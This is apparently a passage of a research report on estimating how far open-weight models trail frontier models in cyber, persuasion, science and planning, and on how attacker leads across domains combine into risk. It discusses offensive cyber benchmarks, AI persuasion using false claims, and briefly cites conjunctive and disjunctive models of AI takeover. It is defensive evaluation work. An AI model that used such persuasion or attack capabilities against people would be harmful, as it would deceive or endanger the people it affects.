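If Kimi K3 really was further behind in cyber, its training may explain why. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with attacks, so those outputs would contain plenty of general coding but little of the most advanced cyber work. This explanation depends on the accusation being true, and it would apply only to models trained this way. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer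 to the frontier in cyber than overall, so Chinese open-weight models don't always lag most in cyber.

Clark instead suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks, which somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. If so, the 95-day figure understates its lag in general ability, and the difference between that lag and its lag in cyber is smaller than it appears.

### Differences within cyber

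Cyber itself contains abilities that don't always move together. CAISI's July results for two American models, with their standard errors, are:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |

Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is more than ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance doesn't explain it. GPT-5.5's lead on the security puzzles is only 1.3 times the standard error, which is within the margin of error. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview's advantage is much larger in one part of cyber than in the other, but not that each model leads in a different part.

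The same thing happened with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. On CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, it scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026). On ExploitBench, Baptista and Chen report a score of 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of attack-development tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. These figures come from Z.ai, which had no obvious reason to understate its own model's performance.

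Outside testers also found GLM-5.3 strong but behind the leading models. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still short of the leaders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with their company's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. They found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits by itself.

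A defender who knew only that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym would badly underestimate the gap between them in building attacks. Anyone who reports a single lag for cyber has to decide how much weight to give each of these skills, so the problem of weights also arises within a single domain.

### Public and private tests

One forum analysis from 2026 found that open-weight models were 4–6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public benchmarks, a problem known as contamination. The analysis covered nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each, it set score thresholds, usually five points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. It discarded cases where a model missing from the data might have crossed first, which left about 110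 measurements.

Training on the tests may not explain the entire difference. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some of the "private" benchmarks were also only partly private.

The analysis also compared types of task, and reasoning had the longest lag. But all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so we can't tell from the data whether the longer lag was due to the type of task or to the benchmarks being private. The same problem affects any comparison between a domain with public tests and one with private tests.

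Contamination may have helped DeepSeek on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but it isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's software scores. DeepSeek's model was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on that benchmark, which tests whether models can repair faults in real software, and 34 points behind on the non-public PortBench. American models also fell further behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as DeepSeek's model on both benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 was two points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 18 behind on PortBench.

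### Dates, budgets and near-ties

A model's lag grows every day after its release until a better model replaces it. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days on 3 December. The lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

The choice of date also affects the cyber estimates. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its capabilities index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the best closed models scored 171. Both institutes had found a lag of four months for GLM-5.2 in the summer, but those estimates measured the time between releases, while the October estimate measured the time up to October. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.3 publicly around the end of August, about four months after GPT-5.5, so the lag would hardly have changed under the summer's method. Epoch AI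 also warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI's figures give little reason to think that cyber lagged further behind than general capabilities. The cyber lag it found is two or three months longer than the four-month general lag it found in the spring, but the four-month figure counts near-ties as catching up. When near-ties don't count, the general lag is six months. The general and cyber figures still differ in date and in how Epoch AI averaged them.

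Computing budgets have a large effect on scores and perhaps a smaller one on lags. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study of 291 tasks by Lyptus Research. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can manage, in hours of human work. Open-weight models were 5.7 months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when it could read and write two million tokens (short pieces of text), and 10.5 hours with ten million. Since the frontier's horizon had been doubling every 5.7 months, the larger budget was worth

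$$5.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of progress. A lag would be badly wrong if one model had the larger budget and the other the smaller. If both get more, the effect may largely cancel. AISI checked this by raising its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens a task and using its full set of 96 narrow tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

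### How much of the spread comes from domains

The table collects the estimates. "At release" means that the lag runs to the trailing model's release.

| Date (2026) | Trailing system | What testers measured | Lag | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months | CAISI, suite fixed in advance, at release |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Developer's chosen tests | 2 months | DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI reads them, at release |
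| January–May | Best open-weight model | General index | 4 months (6 if near-ties don't count) | Epoch AI, daily average |
| Undated | Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | Forum analysis, score thresholds |
| Undated | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Forum analysis, score thresholds |
| Undated | Open-weight models | Cyber time horizon | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, as The Decoder reports |
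| July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months | CAISI, at release |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months | CAISI, at release |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI, at release |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI, at release |
| July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI, at release |
| July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long simulated attacks | More than 7 months | AISI, at release |
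| July | Kimi K3 | General index | 95 days | Raschka, at release |
| September | Open-weight models | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, 60 photos |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, to October |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days (64 at release) | Raschka, to 3 December |

The estimated lags range from two to ten months, but most of the rows differ in several ways at once. The three fairest comparisons keep the model, tester and date the same and change only the type of task. The first compares GLM-5.2's overall lag with its lag in cyber, and the two differ by about two months. The other two compare lags on narrow cyber tasks and long attacks, one for GLM-5.2 and one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these differ by two to three months or more. Since those two are both within cyber, only the first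 bears on how cyber differs from other domains.

The measurement method can change a lag at least as much as the domain can. Using CAISI's tests instead of DeepSeek's added six months, and private benchmarks gave lags about four months longer than public ones. The rule for near-ties changed the lag on Epoch AI's index by two months, and waiting until October added two or three months to GLM-5.3's cyber lag. Method therefore probably accounts for most of the range in the table. The lag estimates are also coarse. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 came out only two months apart, so CAISI's separate figures for GLM-5.2 could be just one frontier release apart.

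Better evidence would come from a single tester running a long series of models with known release dates on new, private tests in every domain, with the difficulty set so that no model scored near the top or bottom. Until somebody does that, a claim that a system is two months further behind in one domain than in another deserves little confidence. The difference in lag between narrow tasks and long attacks looks more dependable, because it appeared in both models that AISI tested. A defender four months behind at separate cyber skills could be seven or more months behind at carrying out a whole operation.

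## Can lag be measured in persuasion, science and planning?

The lag formula needs a score for the trailing system and dated scores for earlier leaders on the same test. Cyber has both, because government institutes have tested one model after another on the same puzzles and simulated attacks. Persuasion, science and planning have no standard test, though researchers have measured parts of all three.

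### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments test AI systems on people instead of exam questions. Each participant rates a political statement from 0 to 100, talks with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' average rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

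Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these studies, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 issues. The work came from AISI and several universities, and *Science* published it in December 2025. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers also measured how much various changes added:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
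|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| The same, among models with identical later training | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| A helper model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

One update to GPT-4o's later training helped about twice as much as a tenfold increase in computation. The updated GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, beating OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which had used an estimated five and 12 times as much computation, respectively.

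The helper's most striking result was with a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. Llama wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the helper, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, chose one of them. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o had used roughly 51 times as much training computation, which should have put it about three points ahead of Llama without the helper.

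In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that developers can fine-tune very small models to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones. The experiments support a narrower claim. Ordinary fine-tuning of the Llama models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The gain came from the helper, which was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model caught up partly by using the larger model's assessments. Still, a system that was far behind in size and training had no measurable lag in persuasion, so a defender couldn't have predicted its persuasiveness from either.

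Over longer periods, models do seem to become more persuasive as their general capabilities improve. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that an older model, Claude 3.5, was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Four models from 2025 were more persuasive than an advertisement. On average, they raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

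### Why a persuasion lag is hard to read off

Chen and colleagues also compared four rival models in November 2025, which is the sort of comparison a lag needs. Each chatbot argued against the participant's own view on immigration or the minimum wage, with either a plain instruction to persuade or the prompt about facts and evidence. The figures are the percentage points by which each chatbot raised the share of people on its side:

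| Model | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 comes first with one prompt and last with the other. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar and statistically clearer drop in an earlier experiment. A real attacker would presumably use whichever prompt worked best, and GPT-5 and Claude tie at about 20 points when each is scored on its better prompt. Claude leads by three points when the two prompts are averaged.

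Release dates don't help much either, since Gemini 3 was the newest of the four models but came third on average. A curve of the best score so far would need many more models, all given the same test. The 9.4 points in the *Science* study can't be compared with the 20 points here, because the first measures a shift on a 100-point scale and the second counts people who changed sides.

The obstacle is mostly one of cost. In the *Science* study, a difference of 1.25 points between two models had a p-value of 0.004, which implies a margin of error of about 0.85 points either way. GPT-4o gained 3.14 points in the 7.7 months between its two versions. If the frontier moved steadily at that pace, the margin of error in the lag would be about

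$$\frac{0.85}{3.14/7.7} \approx 2 \text{ months}$$

That would be precise enough to be useful. But the experiment that produced this precision had nearly 20,000 participants for four models, and testers would have to run the old leaders again alongside each new system. This is because people's opinions, unlike exam questions, change from year to year, and people may also get used to arguing with chatbots.

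A tester would also have to decide what counts as being persuaded, because an attacker may want a signature, a payment or a password more than agreement. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to talk people into signing real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points. Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Across all eight, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18.

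That result doesn't rule out a strong link. With eight data points, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment's correlation of 0.05, across 15 conditions, is compatible with values up to about 0.5. The safer conclusion is that nobody can yet use a model's effect on attitudes to estimate its lag in getting people to act.

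Persuasion results also differed by topic and country in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). This Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded. Because the study tested only one model, it can't measure a lag, but it suggests that a lag measured on British political opinions might not hold for Indian health decisions.

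### Helping people resist

Even a precise persuasion lag would be the wrong measure for defence, because it compares how well systems change minds, which is the attacker's task. The defender's task is to help people judge what they hear, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

People need this help to spot false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at 0.05 with the listener's sense of having heard lies. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

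An aligned AI could check the persuaders' claims. In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. But only 19% of the claims were mostly false, and one model became no more persuasive when researchers told it to use made-up information. Catching every falsehood would probably leave most of the persuasive effect, because a one-sided selection of true facts also persuades people.

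To measure the defence directly, researchers could give half the participants an aligned assistant and see how much less the hostile chatbot persuaded them. The test would need to cover sound conclusions as well as unsound ones, because otherwise an assistant that made people reject everything would get the highest score. None of these experiments measured the defence this way, so there is no defender score to put into the formula.

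The study of expert persuaders suggests that limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could be a defence against AI persuasion, and this needs no clever AI. The study set AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI moved listeners 4.6 points further. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. After eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

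A messaging platform could impose similar limits on strangers. An attacker's AI might still be roughly as persuasive as a champion debater, but the limits would work however far behind the defender's AI was. The AI's effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, so an attacker might have to keep the conversations going.

### Science

Tests of scientific knowledge look most like the exams that the lag formula was made for, but they become too easy as models improve. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 54% in June 2024 to 93% in December 2025, according to figures that Chen and colleagues take from Epoch AI.

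Private tests with harder questions work better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which experts with doctorates averaged 38%. In 2022 the models scored about 40% below the experts, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61% of the marks. The institute keeps a dated record of the best score so far, so anyone who ran a trailing model on the same questions could work out its lag from that record, as long as the model's developer hadn't seen the questions.

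But the answer would cover only test questions. Models overtook the biologists on this test in early 2024 and first wrote workable instructions for laboratory experiments in late 2024. In tests that ran to October 2025, they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Measured against human experts, the same line of models was thus well over a year further ahead in one part of biology than in another.

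Mathematics and theoretical computer science have moved much further. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof invents a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result, which came with a computer-checked proof. Science quizzes don't measure whether a model can produce results like these, even when it scores in the nineties.

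Open problems have no ceiling, and nobody can train on the answers in advance, but they are of limited use for measuring lag. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis offers a rare direct comparison. OpenAI released its result on 26 October. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that one of its internal models had found the core of the company's own refutation on 16 October. The two companies were evidently close, but comparing a release date with a discovery date doesn't establish the lag, or even who was first. Each problem also works only once, because a later model may have read the published proof. And a system that hasn't solved a problem may never have tried it.

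*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models judge research ideas by having them choose between the proposals in 92 pairs, all on AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

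The formula gives a silly answer here, because it would place GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, months behind a model that was already out in August. A lag is meaningful only when the frontier rises by more than the noise, and on this test it hasn't risen at all.

The contrast most likely exists because computers can check a proof but not a research plan. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that rapid progress has so far come mainly on problems with clear right and wrong answers. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof, but they would need experts to judge its taste in research, and experts agree with one another only some of the time.

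Coming up with ideas lies somewhere between the two. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of older models to keep proposing ideas in answer to 155 scientific questions, and counted how many they produced before one was repetitive or incoherent. The counts had a correlation of 0.76 with counts from a general creativity test of the same design. Mathur and colleagues stress that the two tests ranked the models differently, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience. But Epoch AI found about the same correlation between two benchmarks in the same category, so the unevenness isn't unusual. The count has no upper limit, which makes it suitable for measuring lag. However, an idea needs to score only 15 out of 100 for coherence, so a model can do well with many poor ideas.

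A lag profile therefore needs at least three entries for science: answering questions, solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and judging which work is worth doing. A defender against biological attack would also need laboratory skills.

### Planning

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, come closest to giving planning a score of its own. They took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two AI models rate how much of each ability every question demands, from 0 to 5. They then estimated each system's abilities from the questions it got right. If a question needs $K$ abilities, the system has ability $c_k$ in each and the question demands $D_k$, the chance of success is $\sigma(z)$, where

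$$z = \alpha - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-(c_k - D_k)}\right)$$

and $\alpha$ is a constant shared by all the systems. This formula lets the weakest ability count most. Say a system exceeds the demand by 3 in one ability and falls short by 1 in another. With $\alpha$ at zero, its chance of success is 42%. If the formula had simply averaged the two, it would be 73%.

Planning was among the weakest abilities of the six systems tested, averaging 2.0, against 5.6 for factual memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 4.25, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 2.37. If the two were equal in every other ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of success would be at most 6.6 times Gemini 3 Flash's, and would approach that figure only where planning was the bottleneck. Their planning gap is large for two models from the same company, and larger than their gap in knowledge or language.

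Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a 4 in planning is as demanding as a 4 in memory, so which ability counts as "weakest" depends partly on how they wrote the rating scales. Hardly any question demanded more than 3 out of 5 in planning, so the battery provides little evidence about long or difficult plans. The planning estimates were also partly entangled with those for other abilities, because questions tend to need several abilities at once. Six systems, several of them small or old, are too few to draw a frontier. The study shows a gap in planning but doesn't measure a lag.

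Lag on long agent tasks can be measured in months by comparing time horizons, the lengths of task that systems can complete, as Lyptus Research did in cyber. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by the testing organisation METR that the time horizon for a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, a system with half the leader's horizon is about seven months behind.

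That may not be a lag in planning. If a task is made up of equal steps and any mistake means failure, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing 138. Its time horizon has doubled because it makes fewer mistakes, but it may plan no better. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's own figures show that models completed under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025, but not what had improved.

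Strategy games and simulated conflicts are a better test of planning itself, because an opponent punishes short-sighted moves. But their results are win rates, which depend on the opponent. To convert win rates into a lag, testers would have to play each new system against dated versions of the old leaders. Even then, the results wouldn't give a single date if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as happened with the Go programs.

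Pruet and colleagues list planning among the main functions of statecraft that AI could change, and explain why a small lead there could matter suddenly. They define a planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead that a system can reliably evaluate. Some situations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive unless one thinks far enough ahead. Suppose a trap becomes visible only at the 12th decision. An attacker that sees 14 decisions ahead can set it, and a defender that sees 10 will walk into it. A defender that sees 13 will avoid it, despite still being behind the attacker. The lag between these two defenders could be only a month or two, yet a year of lag could make no difference if neither side can see far enough ahead to find the trap.

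This argument is about how planning could work, and Pruet and colleagues do not measure any model's horizon. They say it is an open question what would let AI surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with security officials. One of them, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, thought that AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorbed it. If he is right, two countries with the same model could plan and coordinate very differently, and a test of the model alone would not show the difference. The paper does propose one measure of coordination that is already in units of time, which is how long a country takes to turn its computing power to a national purpose after deciding to do so.

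### The four domains ranked

| Rank | Domain | Main unit | Can anyone read off a lag in months? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyber | Tasks solved, steps completed in an attack | Yes | More simulated networks |
| 2 | Science | Share of questions answered correctly | For questions only | Dated scores for laboratory work and research judgement |
| 3 | Persuasion | Points of opinion change | Not yet | Old leaders tested beside new ones, and any test of resistance |
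| 4 | Planning | Hours of human work | For task length only | A test that separates planning from reliability |

Lag is much easier to measure in cyber than in persuasion, science or planning. The UK AI Security Institute has even tracked how the lag in cyber has changed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for recent open-weight models. Science comes second because it has dated, private question tests, though these cover the part of science that least resembles research.

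The order of the last two, persuasion and planning, is debatable. Only planning has a figure in months, so someone who wanted a number today might swap them. Persuasion ranks higher here because its experiments measure persuasion directly, and a tester with enough money could turn them into a measurement of lag using methods that already work. For planning, researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

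## Does an attacker need to be ahead in one domain or in several?

Even if testers could measure an attacker's lead equally well in cyber, persuasion, science and planning, the defender would still have to combine the four measurements into one judgement of risk. The right way to combine them depends on how the attack works. A house with three outside doors is only as secure as its weakest door, because a burglar needs to open just one. If the doors instead stand one behind another in a corridor, the burglar must open all three, so a single lock the burglar can't pick protects everything behind it.

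### Any one success, or every step

Let $A_d$ be the attacker's lead in domain $d$ minus whatever advantage the defender has there. In an any-one attack, success in a single domain defeats the defender, so the figure that matters most is

$$\max_d A_d$$

which comes from the defender's worst domain. In a chain attack every step must succeed, and the figure that matters most is

$$\min_d A_d$$

which comes from the attacker's worst domain. An attacker that is far ahead in cyber and hopeless at persuasion is dangerous if hacking alone is enough, and may be nearly harmless if it also has to win people over. Strength in cyber doesn't compensate for the missing step.

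*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of a disaster disjunctive if any one of several events could cause it, and conjunctive if every step in a series must happen. Sotala argues for disjunctive thinking about AI ("A or B or C could happen"), while Joe Carlsmith has modelled the risk from power-seeking AI as a set of conditions that must all hold. Both can be right, since there may be several routes to a takeover and each route may have several steps.

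A similar distinction applies to useful work. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that an AI system's best performance matters more when one success is enough, as with finding a correct proof, and its worst performance matters more when one failure could be catastrophic. In an any-one attack, the attacker needs only one success, and a single failure could be catastrophic for the defender.

### A calculation with invented leads

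The figures in this example are invented. There are three domains, and the outcome in each is independent of the others. Ability is on CAISI's scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds. When the two sides are equally able, the defender has an advantage worth 400 points, perhaps because it can inspect its own systems first. If the attacker leads by $\ell$ points in a domain, its odds $o$ and its chance of success $p$ there are

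$$o = 10^{(\ell - 400)/400}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

At parity the odds are 0.1, or a 9.1% chance. A lead of 200 points gives odds of 0.32, or a 24% chance, and a lead of 600 points gives odds of 3.16, or a 76% chance.

Now compare a specialist, which leads by 600 points in one domain and is level in the other two, with an all-rounder that leads by 200 in all three. Both have an average lead of 200. The chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all three attempts fail:

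$$\text{Specialist: } 1 - 0.240 \times 0.909 \times 0.909 = 0.80$$

$$\text{All-rounder: } 1 - 0.760^3 = 0.56$$

To get the chance of succeeding in all three domains, multiply the chances of success:

$$\text{Specialist: } 0.760 \times 0.091 \times 0.091 = 0.006$$

$$\text{All-rounder: } 0.240^3 = 0.014$$

The last row of the table shows what happens if the defender draws level in the specialist's strong domain.

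| Attacker's leads | At least one success | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 0, 0 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 200, 200, 200 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 0.08% |

The specialist is the greater danger if one success is enough, but the all-rounder is more than twice as likely to complete a chain. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as the defender's advantage is the same in every domain, making the leads less equal without changing their average always raises the chance of at least one success and always lowers the chance of succeeding everywhere. (Both $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ are concave in the lead, so each one's total across the domains is highest when the leads are equal.)

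Small differences between domains hardly matter, though. Leads of 300, 150 and 150 also average 200, and they give 58% and 1.3%, almost the same as for the all-rounder. So in this example, one number is nearly enough unless the profile is very uneven.

Adding the specialist's three chances would have given 94% for at least one success, which is too high because a sum counts double and triple successes more than once. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about a related mistake. If someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to a disaster and then adds them up, they can make almost any disaster look likely.

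### Linked outcomes, repeated attempts and limited damage

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the example. Scores in different domains mostly rise together, so testers who underestimate an attacker in one domain have probably underestimated it in the others. Suppose they estimate the all-rounder's lead at 200 in each domain, but the true lead is equally likely to be 400 in all of them or 0 in all of them. The chance of at least one success is still 56%, but the chance of completing the chain rises from 1.4% to 6.3%, because an attacker good enough for one step is probably good enough for the rest.

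People who estimate the probability of a chain one step at a time tend to miss that success at earlier steps is evidence about later ones. If they suppose that the attacker has completed two steps, they should conclude that it is more capable than they thought and raise their estimate for the third. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* observes that people struggle to update enough on a success they have only imagined.

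In the extreme case, a single event, such as whether the defenders are alert that day, decides the outcome in every domain. The attacker's chance of at least one success then falls to its chance in its best domain, and its chance of succeeding everywhere rises to its chance in its worst. These chances are 76% and 9% for the specialist, and both are 24% for the all-rounder. Linked outcomes therefore help the defender when the attacker needs only one success and hurt the defender when the attacker must succeed in every domain.

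Repeated attempts favour the attacker in both cases. Even with parity in every domain, ten independent rounds would raise the chance of at least one success from 25% to 94%. For a chain, it matters a great deal whether the attacker keeps what it has gained. If every failure sends the specialist back to the start, ten attempts give it a 6% chance of finishing. If it keeps each completed step and gets ten tries at each, the chance is 38%. A defender that can undo an attacker's progress, for instance by finding and cancelling stolen access, could be much safer without being any more capable. (Defenders may also learn from failed attacks, which would make later attempts harder.)

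If the defender can survive one defeat but not two, the specialist wins only 13% of the time, down from 80%, and the all-rounder wins 15% of the time. Because the two attackers are nearly equal here, their average lead is a fair guide to the danger. Backup systems and emergency supplies could therefore make a lead in a single domain less decisive, as well as reduce the harm from one attack.

### When both sides choose where to fight

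The calculation treats each side's effort as fixed. Economists who study conflict let both sides choose how much effort to put in and where. They use a contest success function, which *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) describes as relating an attack's expected outcome to what the attacker and the defender invest.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) introduced two of the standard terms in a study of shared goods, not war. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only as much of a good as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. Hirshleifer found that people's tendency to contribute too little is much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule.

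A chain attack is easier to stop than one where any single breach is fatal, because one good defence breaks the chain. But if separate companies or agencies guard the different domains, they may be more tempted to leave the job to one another. When any breach is fatal, each guard has a strong reason to work hard because it knows that its own failure would lose everything.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs only one. If there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even when it has an advantage on each, and it sometimes gives up without a fight. A defender with a zero payoff may still win, but the expected benefit of defending is no greater than the resources it uses.

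In the invented example, the attacker's chance of at least one success rises sharply with the number of domains. With parity and a 400-point defensive advantage in every domain, that chance is 25% with three domains, 53% with eight and 85% with 20. Parity in the decisive domains might therefore be enough for safety if there are three of them but not if there are 20, so a defender needs to know how many there are.

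Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, put both kinds of attack into one model. Whoever commits more force to a target wins it. A weakest-link network falls if the attacker wins any target in it, and a best-shot network falls only if the attacker wins them all. The attacker needs to bring down just one network. If network $j$ has $n_j$ targets, the defender's exposure is

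$$E = \sum_{\text{weakest-link}} n_j + \sum_{\text{best-shot}} \frac{1}{n_j}$$

Three targets, any one of which would be fatal, give an exposure of 3. Three links that the attacker must all break give an exposure of one third, which is nine times lower. The outcome depends on

$$\alpha = \frac{v_D}{v_A E}$$

where $v_D$ is what holding out is worth to the defender and $v_A$ is what winning is worth to the attacker. Say holding out is worth twice as much as winning. Against an any-one attack on three targets, $\alpha$ is 2/3. The defender's expected payoff is zero, and it leaves everything undefended a third of the time. With a three-link chain, $\alpha$ is 6, and the attacker doesn't attack at all five times out of six.

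When success at any one target is enough, Kovenock and Roberson's attacker strikes a single target at random. The defender's best reply can be to make all its defences strong or weak together. This takes no more resources on average than varying them separately, and an attacker then gains nothing by striking a second target with the same force or less. The same effect cut the all-rounder's chance from 56% to 24% when a single event decided everything.

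In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested the game with human players. When the larger force always won, attackers hit a single random target more than 80% of the time, much as the theory predicts. Under a lottery rule, where extra force only improves the odds, the theory says an attacker should strike every target, but according to a later version of the paper, people still struck only one. The lottery rule is closer to the odds in the invented example, so an AI that planned better than the people in the experiment might attack every target at once.

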